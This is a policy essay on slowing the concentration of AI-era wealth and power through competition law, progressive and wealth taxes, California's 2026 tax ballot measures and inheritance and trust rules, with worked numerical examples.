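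The Commission opened the investigations in November 2025 and announced its preliminary view in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported in October that officials had drafted the final decision and planned to adopt it in November, though the date could slip. The companies would then have six months to comply. On that schedule, the duties would apply from May 2027, 18 months after the investigations began.

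For a new service that does meet the quantitative thresholds, the DMA can be slower. The service must have enough users for three financial years in a row. Its owner then has two months to notify the Commission, which has 45 working days to designate it, and the owner has another six months to comply. That adds up to nearly four years. The table shows what these delays would mean for a company that starts with 25% of a market.

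| Process | Lag | Share at the end, 5-point gap | Share at the end, 50-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cloud investigation, on the planned schedule | 1.5 years | 26% | 41% |
| DMA thresholds, for a new service | 3.8 years | 29% | 69% |
| Google search case, filing to remedy | 4.9 years | 30% | 79% |
| Google search case, filing to appeal hearing | 6.1 years | 31% | 88% |

With a gap of 50 points, only the cloud investigation would finish before the company reached half the market. That investigation relies on officials' judgement instead of a fixed number.

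The DMA's list of services has no category for AI chatbots. The Commission decided not to add generative AI in its first review of the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. According to the Commission's *DMA Review*, it will instead examine whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", which are already on the list. In January 2026, it also opened two proceedings to specify how Google must share search data and give other companies' AI services access to its systems.

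Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, although people ask both the same kinds of question. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud services, and recommended investigating both for strategic market status.

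The drag from these regimes is harder to estimate than the lag. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) credits the DMA with a surge in the use of alternative browsers and with new app stores on Apple's devices. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into possible breaches. Two had led to fines, and four were still open, including one from March 2024. The Commission fined Apple €500 million, less than 0.2% of its annual sales, and Meta €200 million. Even if a fine of 10% of sales made a leader with a 50-point growth gap 10% smaller, the leader would make up the loss in about eleven weeks.

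### Bright lines or case by case

Some critics conclude that the law should forbid certain structures without requiring proof of harm. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and two other organisations called for bright-line rules that are easy to administer. One of their proposals would ban large cloud providers from owning, or profiting from a stake in, large commercial AI services. The Open Markets Institute calls the review of the DMA a missed opportunity to deal with cloud computing and AI.

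A ban on ownership avoids several of the difficulties above. Officials can check compliance from company records without defining a market, and the ban would cover minority stakes as well as mergers. It would also block one way for companies to turn power in computing into power in AI. But it would not limit the growth of a developer with no cloud business. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer that builds its own data centres and rents out spare capacity counts as a cloud provider.

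Opponents reply that AI markets are already competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download, and customers can often switch by changing a few lines of code. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, argues that technology-specific rules go out of date quickly, and that the DMA may already be ageing as AI changes how people reach online services. It says traditional competition law adapts better because its standards are open-ended.

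A company's size can also make its AI cheaper. Suppose a leading model costs $5 billion to develop. One company with 500 million users has to recover $10 from each of them. If five companies each develop such a model and have 100 million users each, they have to recover $50 per user. A strict limit on company size could therefore raise prices or leave everyone with weaker models.

The evidence supports the opponents on AI models, but much less on the chips and data centres that the models need, because a few companies control most of that supply. The Google and Meta cases also weaken the claim that open-ended standards adapt well, since the courts took about five years to apply them. Competition between AI developers is a good reason not to break one up today, but it also makes this the best time to agree on a rule, because no single company is yet strong enough to block it.

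As a possible compromise, the DMA lets the Commission investigate and designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. The Commission may then impose only the duties needed to keep the market open. For AI, this could avoid the three-year wait in the user test. But it would lose the certainty of a numerical threshold, because officials would have to predict which company would soon become entrenched and defend that prediction in court.

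## Testing progressive taxes

Competition law does little about a company that grows by winning customers, or about the fortunes its owners make. Progressive taxes apply directly to those fortunes, at rates that rise with a person's income or wealth, and the tax authority can collect them without proving that anyone did wrong. How much these taxes slow the growth of a fortune depends mainly on what the government taxes.

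### Income, gains and wealth

Income tax hardly affects a founder who takes a salary of one dollar and keeps a fortune in shares. Most countries tax the gain on shares only when they are sold, so the founder decides when to be taxed. The founder can get money to spend without selling, because banks lend against shares and a loan does not count as income. Suppose the shares are worth $100 billion and grow by 10% a year, and the founder borrows $100 million every year at 5% interest. After ten years the founder owes about $1.3 billion, owns shares worth $259 billion and has paid no tax on the gain.

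A wealth tax applies whether or not the founder sells. An annual tax of 2% cuts growth from 10% to 8%. A government could also tax unsold gains every year as income.

| Tax on $1 billion growing by 10% a year | Drag (points a year) | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of gains on sale, for an owner who never sells | 0 | $17.4 billion |
| 25% of gains on sale, for an owner who sells after 30 years | 1.0 | $13.3 billion |
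| 2% of wealth every year | 2.0 | $10.1 billion |
| 25% of all gains every year, sold or unsold | 2.5 | $8.8 billion |

(The wealth tax applies to the value at the start of each year.)

A wealth tax takes a smaller share of a fortune's gains the faster the fortune grows. At 2% a year, it takes half the gain of a fortune that grows by 4%, but only a twenty-fifth of the gain of one that grows by 50%. A 25% tax on all gains takes the same share at any growth rate, so it cuts growth of 50% to 37.5%. But it still leaves the leader ahead, and Boghosian and Börgers found in their model that a tax on gains alone delays concentration without preventing it.

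A one-time levy does not keep slowing the growth of wealth. If an owner pays 5% of their wealth once and the rest grows by 10% a year, they are back at the old level in about half a year. With growth of 50% a year, this takes less than seven weeks.

Progressive rates also stop rising at the top bracket. In 2013 Piketty proposed a global tax on capital, with nothing due on the first €1 million, 1% on wealth between €1 million and €5 million, and 2% above that. Someone with €10 million would pay 1.4% of their wealth. Someone with €1 billion would pay almost exactly 2%, and so would someone with €1 trillion. Piketty also considered rates of 5% or 10% on fortunes above €1 billion, but any schedule with a top rate takes nearly the same share of wealth from all of the very richest people, who matter most here.

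A tax on owners does not shrink their companies either. If an owner sells shares to pay it, the company still has as many computers as before. The founder in the discussion of term limits holds 15% of a company's shares and 64% of its votes. If the founder sells 2% of this stake every year to pay a wealth tax, and the buyers get ordinary shares, the founder still has 58% of the votes after ten years and keeps a majority for almost 25.

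### The efficiency objection

Many economists think governments should avoid taxing capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) set out the argument and ask whether it would still hold under transformative AI. They separate the normal return on capital, which is the minimum investors need in order to invest, from rents, which are returns above that minimum.

A tax on the normal return discourages saving, and its effect compounds. If savings earn 5% and the state takes 40% of that, a saver who waits one year has about 2% less to spend than without the tax, and one who waits 30 years has 44% less. The tax therefore falls most heavily on people who postpone spending, and the economy ends up with less capital. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing such a tax with a higher tax on consumption can leave everyone at least as well off. The result assumes, among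 other things, that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes. Some specialists reject the policy conclusion, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who in 2011 recommended taxing capital income.

The objection is stronger against a tax meant to raise revenue than against one meant to limit power. People in the model care about what they consume and how much they work, and nobody uses capital to control anyone else. With no labour in the economy, the model's ideal policy is an extremely high consumption tax and no tax on capital income. Everyone would then consume the same amount, but a few owners could still decide what every factory and data centre does. For someone worried about a dominant AI actor, a tax that slows the leader's accumulation has a benefit as well as a drawback.

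### As labour income shrinks

Modern governments depend mainly on taxes on labour income, with consumption taxes in a supporting role. Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages in which AI could erode these tax bases. In the first, AI replaces most human labour, but people remain the main consumers. The most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

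where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people reduce their work when their take-home pay falls. With an ε of 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when labour receives two-thirds of income, 33% when it receives 40%, and less than 10% when it receives a tenth. The United States collects about a quarter of its GDP in taxes. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on labour could raise that much.

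The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, denies that the labour share will fall. Its founder, Robert Atkinson, has long argued that competition makes firms pass the savings from automation on to customers, whose extra spending creates other jobs. That has happened with earlier machines, and if it happens again, labour taxes will keep working. But the argument holds only if there is still work that people do better or more cheaply than machines, and transformative AI by definition leaves very little of it.

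For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on consumption taxes. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, and it does not penalise saving. Replacing all current American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. If evasion limits how high the rate can go, they accept a tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to redistribute.

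This tax could pay for public services, but it would do almost nothing to slow the accumulation of wealth. An owner with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year would pay $37.5 million, less than 0.04% of the fortune, and could invest the rest in chips and robots.

Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing rents heavily in both stages, because a tax on rents does not discourage useful investment. The standard example is unimproved land, whose supply does not shrink when the state taxes it. Radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly profits could become more important examples. One option is a windfall tax that would act as an automatic limit by starting when a company's return passes a set threshold.

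Rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth returns $15 billion. The winner made a profit of $14 billion, but across all ten companies the investors made only $5 billion on $10 billion. If the state took everything the winner earned above a 10% return and gave no refund for the failures, the investors would lose $8.9 billion, and few would invest again. A fair tax on rents would therefore have to share losses as well as gains, which is hard in practice.

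Existing taxes on company profits collect little from an AI company that is expanding. They generally let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which nearly exempts the normal return on investment. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on debt-financed investment can even be negative when tax law lets companies depreciate assets faster than they actually lose value. A company that spends all its revenue on deductible research and equipment may have no taxable profit while its computing capacity doubles.

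### Taxing autonomous AI as a harvest

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves. A tax on human consumption then covers only a small part of the economy, so the state has to tax capital itself. The same problem arises if a few owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest of their income.

The model has one AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year it produces output and spends part of it on its own goals. The state takes a fixed share of the rest in tax and gives it to people to consume. What remains is next year's capital. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. This tax rate does not depend on the AI's productivity or goals.

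Suppose 100 units of capital grow to 120 in a year, after the AI entity's own spending. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2, so the entity's capital grows by about 15% a year instead of 20% and quadruples in ten years. In Korinek and Lockwood's example where people care more about a steady standard of living, the best rate is about 11%. At that rate, the capital would still grow by about 7% a year. Stopping its growth would take a tax of nearly 17%. The harvesting rule shows how people could live well from an AI economy they don't own. It isn't meant to stop the AI's owner from becoming dominant, since the model begins with the AI entity owning everything.

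Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, comments on an earlier draft and is less worried about taxing capital while humans remain in charge. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly because these taxes help people see the political and economic system as legitimate, a benefit that may far outweigh the loss of efficiency. In a world of abundance, a reduction in investment would matter even less.

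Weinzierl asks why the AI would "allow" us to tax it if humans are not in charge. A tax authority needs courts to enforce its claims and, as a last resort, police who can seize property. If an AI system controlled both, any tax it paid would be voluntary. The state therefore has to establish its ability to collect before the second stage, while the owners still depend on public institutions.

### Robot, compute and token taxes

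Several proposals would tax the most visible parts of an AI economy. Korinek and Lockwood judge these proposals by whether they tax equipment or final consumption.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Korinek and Lockwood's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly for the second stage, because it discourages productive investment |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware or its capacity | Mainly for the second stage, for the same reason |
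| Token tax | Text, images and other AI output | Suitable for the first stage if businesses are exempt |
| Tax on robot or digital services | Services sold to consumers | Suitable for the first stage |

Korinek and Stiglitz give a reason to tax robots earlier. They argue that a tax on machines that replace workers could steer inventors towards machines that make workers more productive. But this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

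These rankings nearly reverse if the aim is to limit power. A token tax on consumers would not apply when an AI company uses its best model internally to design the next one. A compute tax would, because the company needs chips whether or not it has customers. But Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting computers used for AI development, the activity that could give one company a decisive lead. Exempting small developers and taxing the largest ones would preserve more of the drag on the companies most likely to gain that lead, though it would hinder some research.

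### Owners who can move

Trammell and Patel conclude that if AI replaces labour, a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be practically the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. It has to be global because a single country that taxes capital heavily may lose investment and rich residents to its neighbours. Each government then has a reason to set its rate slightly lower than the others.

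The evidence on how many rich people leave is mixed. In a 2016 study of American tax returns, the sociologist Cristobal Young and his colleagues found that 2.4% of people earning at least $1 million moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. Business owners often have reasons to stay, such as customers, colleagues and families nearby. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that raising the top wealth tax rate in Scandinavia by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers there by about 2%.

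Marius Brülhart and his colleagues found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth there rose by at least 43% within six years. Only about a quarter of the rise came from people moving. These estimates describe modest taxes on ordinary millionaires. If a handful of people own most AI capital, one person's departure could matter more than the average effect.

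Governments can limit how much tax people avoid by moving away. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and those who give up citizenship can owe tax on gains from assets they haven't sold. A federal wealth tax would therefore be harder to escape than a state one, though it is unclear whether the US Constitution allows it. Taxes on data centres would also be hard to avoid quickly, because moving a building full of chips and its power supply takes much longer than changing the owner's residence. Companies could still build new data centres elsewhere.

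International agreements have had limited success. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays less in one country, others can collect the difference. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted multinationals based in the United States from the two main rules that allow this. American multinationals still have to pay any minimum tax that another country charges on profits made within its borders. The exemption matters for AI because many of the leading developers and chip companies are American.

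No comparable minimum exists for individuals. In 2024 the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed to the G20, a group of large economies, that the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. He estimated this would raise $200–250 billion a year. Even if every country adopted it, the tax would slow the annual growth of a billionaire's wealth by at most 2 percentage points, and by less for those who already pay some tax.

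### California votes on a wealth tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on what would have been the first tax on billionaires' assets in any American state. California taxes income, including gains on sales, but people pay nothing for owning financial assets, according to *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, part of the California Secretary of State's official voter guide.

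Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on California residents worth more than $1 billion. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored it to make up for federal cuts. According to the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the tax would have been due in 2027, and billionaires could have paid over five years at extra cost. The tax excluded real estate and most pensions and retirement accounts, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, 5% of the $2 trillion they said about 200 billionaires owned. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected only "tens of billions".

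Supporters also wrote in the guide that the wealth of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had doubled to nearly $300 billion since the 2024 presidential election. A fortune that doubles in under two years grows enough to replace a 5% levy in less than two months, so the tax would have been a very weak limit on power.

A University of California poll in March 2026 found that 52% of registered voters favoured California's proposed billionaire tax (Scot Scoop, *Proposed billionaire tax divides California ahead of November vote*). In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Governor Gavin Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count of 9 November. Opponents had spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, *Billionaires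 spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026).

Technology billionaires also put two countermeasures on the ballot. One, Proposition 42, bans new state taxes on owning personal property, which includes shares, business interests and intellectual property but not real estate. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, put billionaires' spending on it at $159 million. This sum probably overlaps with the $378 million, since one committee worked on both campaigns.

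Proposition 42 passed narrowly. The Associated Press called the result on 13 November, when the measure led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes* reports just over 51% in favor and nearly 49% against. These figures are not final, because the state has until 11 December to certify the count, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

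### Why the tax lost

Money is a plausible part of the explanation. The $378 million was less than 0.4% of what supporters expected the tax to raise, so the campaign would have been a good investment for the billionaires even if it had only slightly improved their chances. The spending is also an example of economic power turning into political power. But opponents had arguments that did not depend on who paid for the advertisements.

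Opponents argued that a one-time tax could not pay for health care every year, and that the legislature might later extend it to ordinary savers. They also objected that the tax revenue would bypass California's rules on school funding. Supporters replied that the tax could apply only to billionaires. The Proposition 42 campaign told voters that taxing savings would mean taxing the same money twice.

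Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* cites an estimated net loss of $25 billion, after counting the revenue from the levy. The Legislative Analyst expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax. At that rate, even if the levy raised only $30 billion, the losses would take more than 30 years to exceed the revenue, ignoring interest and any companies that also moved.

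Proposition 40 was designed to tax billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, months before the vote, so that they could not avoid the tax by moving. The California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to this date in *Billionaire tax explained*. Setting an early residency date could work only for a one-time tax, because billionaires could move before the second payment of an annual tax. Proposition 42 now also restricts retroactive taxes.

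Much of the Democratic Party's usual coalition opposed Proposition 40, including Newsom, the California Teachers Association and the state's Planned Parenthood affiliates. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees both results as part of a long record of Californians voting against higher taxes.

But the same voters approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent a tax increase on high incomes that would have expired in 2031. According to the California Secretary of State's *Quick Reference Guide*, the increase applies to individuals earning more than $371,000 and brings in $5 billion to $15 billion a year. The teachers' association and Planned Parenthood supported this one. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) describe the results as mixed signals in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*. Voters in Washington also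 upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates on high incomes.

These results show that many voters will tax the rich, but we can't use them to separate the effect of campaign spending from the effect of a tax's design. ABC News reports that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was far lower than in California. Billionaires had less reason to fight taxes on income, because they owe little under those taxes if they don't sell their assets. California kept the tax that does little to slow the growth of its largest fortunes and banned the kind that could have slowed it steadily.

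The ban is also harder to reverse than ordinary tax law because legislators cannot override Proposition 42. Only another statewide vote can undo it, and the union has said it plans to try again in 2028. Entrenchment can therefore protect the people a limit was supposed to restrain.

### A verdict for each tax base

The table assumes an owner whose wealth grows by 50% a year and who reinvests almost everything.

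| Tax base | Drag (points a year) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | About 0 | Fails as a limit, and loses its revenue as AI replaces workers |
| Consumption | About 0 | Can fund public services in the first stage, but does not restrain owners |
| Gains on sale | 0 until a sale | Fails, because the owner controls the trigger |
| All gains, at 25% a year | 12.5 | The best of the current proposals when growth is fast, but never closes the gap alone |
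| Wealth, at 2% a year | 2 | Useful when the gap is a few points, and negligible when it is 50 |
| Wealth, 5% once | No lasting drag | Raises money, but delays the owner by only weeks |
| Company profits | Often near 0 | Weak if companies can deduct what they reinvest |
| Rents | Potentially high | Promising if officials can tell rents from rewards for risk |
| Computing capacity | Depends on the rate | Reaches internal use of AI, but only if the largest developers are not exempt |

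Taxing unsold gains or wealth also requires valuing assets every year, which is easy for listed shares but hard for a private AI company whose value might double between funding rounds. The state could accept payment in shares, which would avoid some disputes over value and mean owners didn't have to sell in a bad year.

Tax rates high enough to keep a very fast-growing owner from pulling ahead would amount to a change of ownership. If everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year and one owner's grows by 50%, holding that owner to 3% would take a tax of 94% on gains or 47% on wealth. A government that expects such growth could buy a stake early through a public investment fund, which Korinek and Lockwood suggest as preparation for the first stage. A fund that owns 20% of a company receives 20% of its growth, however fast, without a new tax each year. But if officials can vote the fund's shares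 as they like, the fund adds to the power of whoever runs the government.

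## Testing inheritance rules

Inheritance rules apply when an owner dies, an event that is easy to verify, and the person who built the fortune is no longer there to resist. A wealth tax, by contrast, needs a new valuation every year, and a living owner can spend heavily to defeat it. But inheritance rules take effect only about once in a generation, and they don't reach some of the most powerful owners, such as corporations, because those owners never die.

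### Rules attached to death

An estate tax applies to everything a dead person owned, while an inheritance tax applies to what each heir receives. The United States has an estate tax that exempts the first $15 million for deaths in 2026 and the first $15.48 million for deaths in 2027, and takes 40% of the rest, according to ustax.tools' *Federal Estate Tax Exemption for 2027*. If someone dies in 2026 and leaves $100 million to their children, the estate owes $34 million. Married couples can exempt twice as much.

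Other rules disperse property without raising money for the state. France's Napoleonic Code of 1804 stopped parents from leaving everything to an eldest son. A parent with one child could leave at most half the estate to other people, a parent with two children a third, and a parent with three or more a quarter. The children shared the rest equally, and French law still uses these fractions. If two children split a fortune every 30 years, each branch's wealth grows more slowly by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year. With three children, the reduction is 3.7 points.

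A fortune left to an only child isn't divided, and the L'Oréal cosmetics fortune has passed to an only child twice. Marriages between heirs also put fortunes back together. *Inheritances, social classes, and wealth distribution* (Patrício and Araújo, 2021) models a society in which people get wealth only by inheriting it and siblings share equally. With realistic family sizes, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal wealth) to 1 (one person owns everything), settles at about 0.3, compared with Trammell and Patel's figure of 0.75 for the United States. But when people in the model marry within their own class, the richest families end up much further ahead.

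From 1682, English judges developed another limit, the rule against perpetuities. It applied to trusts, in which trustees manage property for others. A gift in trust was void unless it was certain to pass to a definite owner no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. The dead could therefore control property for about a century at most.

Medieval English kings had already dealt with an owner that never died, the Church. When a feudal tenant died, his heir paid the lord a fee to take over the land. Land given to the Church never passed to an heir, so it stopped producing these fees. In 1279 Edward I banned such gifts in the Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand"). The Crown then raised money by selling licences to make them.

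### What 40% once in a generation amounts to

If a tax takes 40% of a fortune every 30 years, the average drag is

−ln(1 − 0.4)/30 = 0.017

or about 1.7 points a year. The table shows what this does to an owner who starts with a 10% share and dies after 30 years, if the state consumes the proceeds.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Share just before the tax | Share just after | Time to make up the loss |
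|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 8.3% | 51 years |
| 5 | 33.2% | 23.0% | 10 years |
| 20 | 97.8% | 96.4% | 2.6 years |

The tax more than cancels a lifetime of faster growth when the gap is 1 point, but hardly matters when it is 20 points. With a 20-point gap, the tax also comes too late, because the owner's share exceeds 50% after 11 years.

Large fortunes can already grow quickly. UBS (2026), a Swiss bank, counts more than 3,000 billionaires with a record $19.7 trillion between them. Their combined wealth rose by 25% in a year, according to *Billionaire wealth surges to record $19.7 trillion on AI-fueled moonshot bets* (Randall, 2026). Part of that increase came from people who had just become billionaires, so existing fortunes together grew by less than 25%.

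### What the tax takes in practice

The actual drag is far below 1.7 points. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. Members who died married paid 0.8% of their wealth in estate tax, and those who died single paid about 7%. The single members' estates reported only 39% of the wealth *Forbes* estimated. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, left 45% of the reported wealth taxable, and the tax took 39% of that taxable amount.

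Only about 1% of the group dies each year, so estate and gift taxes take 0.03–0.04% of its wealth a year. The economist David Splinter objects that *Forbes* counts family wealth that several relatives report on separate tax returns (Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025)). This could explain part of the missing 61%. But even if the estates had reported every dollar, the taxes would have taken only about 0.1% of the group's wealth a year.

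For an estate of $100 billion, the exemption saves only $6 million, so other rules matter much more. Anything left to a spouse isn't taxed until the spouse dies, and anything left to charity is never taxed. Heirs also count their gain on an asset from its value on the day the owner died, according to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on estate taxes*. If a founder's shares cost $1 million and are worth $1 billion at death, an heir who sells them immediately owes almost no tax on the $999 million gain. A founder who lives on loans against the shares can therefore avoid tax on the gain for life, and the heirs never pay it either.

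Heirs lose this reset if the owner gives the shares away while alive, as Farrell Fritz's *IRS Hands "Trump Account" Donors a Gift Tax Break* notes. But an early gift to a trust keeps all later growth out of the estate. In 1983, South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last. Many American states have since done the same or extended the limit to centuries. Florida now allows trusts to last 1,000 years. Suppose someone uses the exemption to put $15 million into such a trust, and it grows by 5% a year. After 90 years it holds $1.2 billion. If it were taxed at 40% every 30 years, it would hold about $260 million.

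States had a financial reason to repeal the rule, because trusts bring business to local banks and lawyers. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished it. Competition also helped end death duties in Australia. Queensland abolished its duties in 1977, and the other states and the federal government followed within a few years, partly because they feared losing wealthy retirees.

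### How quickly fortunes disperse

Heirs often shrink a fortune more than taxes do, by spending it, giving it away, investing it badly and dividing it among their children. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) studied turnover on the *Forbes* list and concluded that descendants typically halve their inherited wealth, relative to GDP per head, every 20 years or less. That is a drag of at least 3.5 percentage points a year, twice that of a fully enforced estate tax.

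More recent evidence suggests that this dispersal has slowed. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, linked relatives on the list into families and followed them from 1985 to 2020. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families also entered the top 100. Fernholz and Hagler caution that the list may have become more accurate, which would also make it look more stable.

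Some families have not dispersed their wealth. The Institute for Policy Studies calculates in its *Billionaire Bonanza 2018 Report* (2018) that the combined wealth of the Waltons, Kochs and Marses grew by nearly 6,000% from 1982, or about 12% a year. The institute chose these three families for their success, so they are hardly typical. But even if a typical heir's wealth declines, a limit on power has to restrain the few families whose wealth keeps growing.

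### Owners that do not die

An estate tax, like any tax on owners, does not shrink the company itself. A founder can also leave the shares to a foundation, which receives them tax-free and can hold them indefinitely. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel point out that this would do little to limit their growth if returns were many times higher. A foundation that earned 50% a year and paid out 5% would still grow by about 45% a year.

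AI could make trusts more durable too. Human trustees retire, disagree about what the founder wanted and sometimes give in to impatient heirs. An AI system trained on the founder's letters and decisions could apply the same wishes to new situations for centuries. Trust law generally requires a trustee to be a person or a company, but a trust company could let an AI system make its decisions.

Longer lives would weaken the tax even for human owners. If fortunes changed hands every 60 years instead of every 30, a 40% tax would slow their growth by only 0.9 percentage points a year.

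### Why inheritance may matter more

Trammell and Patel expect inheritance to become more important under full automation. Young people could no longer build savings from wages, and new founders would no longer displace old families. A child's wealth would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and what share they passed on. A family that squandered its fortune could almost never recover, so cautious owners would have more reason to put money in trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly.

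The claim would be weaker if people continued to found important companies, or if AI kept creating new kinds of capital that established families failed to buy in time. A reader's comment on the essay takes the second possibility further, arguing that AI systems would spot new opportunities before human investors did and would end up owning nearly everything, instead of today's heirs. Inheritance rules would then not apply to the main owners.

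Even if Trammell and Patel are right, inheritance rules would mostly affect how long a dominant position lasts. With a growth gap of 20 points or more, an owner could become dominant long before dying.

They also give an economic reason to tax inheritances more heavily than other wealth. People on average care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending, and around half of what they leave is money they had expected to live to use. A tax on large inheritances should therefore be less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on the living. They suggest combining it with subsidies for people who inherit little.

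### Replacing death with a calendar

For owners that do not die, a law can use a fixed date as the trigger. Several countries already do this.

| Rule | Interval | What it takes | Drag (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tax on family foundations | 30 years | Up to 30% of assets | 1.2 |
| British charge on many trusts | 10 years | Up to 6% of assets | 0.6 |
| Canadian deemed sale for most family trusts | 21 years | Tax on gains, sold or unsold | About 1.3 if assets grow by 10% a year |

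(The Canadian figure uses Ontario's top rate on gains, about 27%.)

These rules show that the idea can work, but owners find exceptions. Germany taxes a family foundation every 30 years as if its assets had passed to heirs. But in June 2025 the country's highest tax court ruled that a Swiss family foundation run from Germany did not have to pay (MTR Legal's *BFH on family foundation and inheritance tax*). The foundation lacked legal capacity in Germany, although its board members lived there (PwC's *No substitute inheritance tax liability for foreign family foundation without legal capacity*). Canadian trusts can usually put off the tax by handing assets to beneficiaries before the 21 years are up. A better rule would apply to any entity that people in the country control or benefit from, whatever its legal form.

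The interval between charges also has to match the growth gap. A 40% charge holds an owner's share steady if the number of years between charges is about 51 divided by the gap in percentage points. That is about 51 years for a gap of 1 point, 10 years for 5 points and 2.6 years for 20 points. For a gap of 50 points, the charge would have to come about once a year, which would make it a 40% annual wealth tax.

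A deemed sale taxes the owner as if they had sold everything on a set date. It would end the reset at death and could cover trusts and companies' stakes in other companies. But waiting years between deemed sales weakens the tax considerably. If assets grow by 50% a year, a 25% tax on gains every ten years cuts the growth rate only to about 46%, while the same tax collected every year cuts it to 37.5%.

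A maximum lifetime for trusts would restore the purpose of the rule against perpetuities. England now allows most trusts to last 125 years, which is far too long if AI speeds up growth. With a 30-year limit, trustees would have to hand the property to living people, and the ordinary inheritance tax would apply when those people died. The law would have to count the years a fortune had spent in earlier trusts, or trustees could move it to a new trust and begin another 30 years.

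### Family property, charity and forced sales

Many people save and build businesses partly for their children, and regard a farm or firm as belonging to the whole family, so lawmakers often exempt family businesses from inheritance tax. In Germany, heirs to a family business could once avoid the tax completely if they kept the business for seven years and maintained its total wages, according to International Tax Review's *Inheritance relief on business property transfer unconstitutional*. The wage condition did not apply to firms with 20 or fewer employees. Germany has since tightened these rules, but under the old version, heirs to a hugely valuable AI company might have avoided the tax without meeting the wage condition, because such a company might need only a handful of employees. An exemption with a fixed ceiling on value is safer because it can protect a farm without also protecting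 a data centre.

German family firms still object to the tax. The Foundation for Family Businesses' *Germany imposes higher inheritance taxes than others* (2024) argues that many countries levy no such tax or offer exemptions. This complaint about competitiveness is reasonable, and it gives countries another reason to agree on common rules.

Charities can object that a periodic charge takes money from good causes. Lawmakers could exempt whatever a foundation pays to independent charities and tax only what it accumulates, since a foundation that spends its money quickly poses little risk of permanent power. This would still hurt a university or museum that depends on a permanent endowment, so lawmakers could also exempt endowments below a certain size.

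Owners may also have to sell a business to pay the tax, perhaps when prices are low. American law already lets the estates of some business owners pay over about 14 years, and payment in shares would help here too. Forced sales are also dangerous if one AI actor has far more money than anyone else, because it could buy the businesses. The law could spread the payment dates over many years and bar the largest actors from buying.

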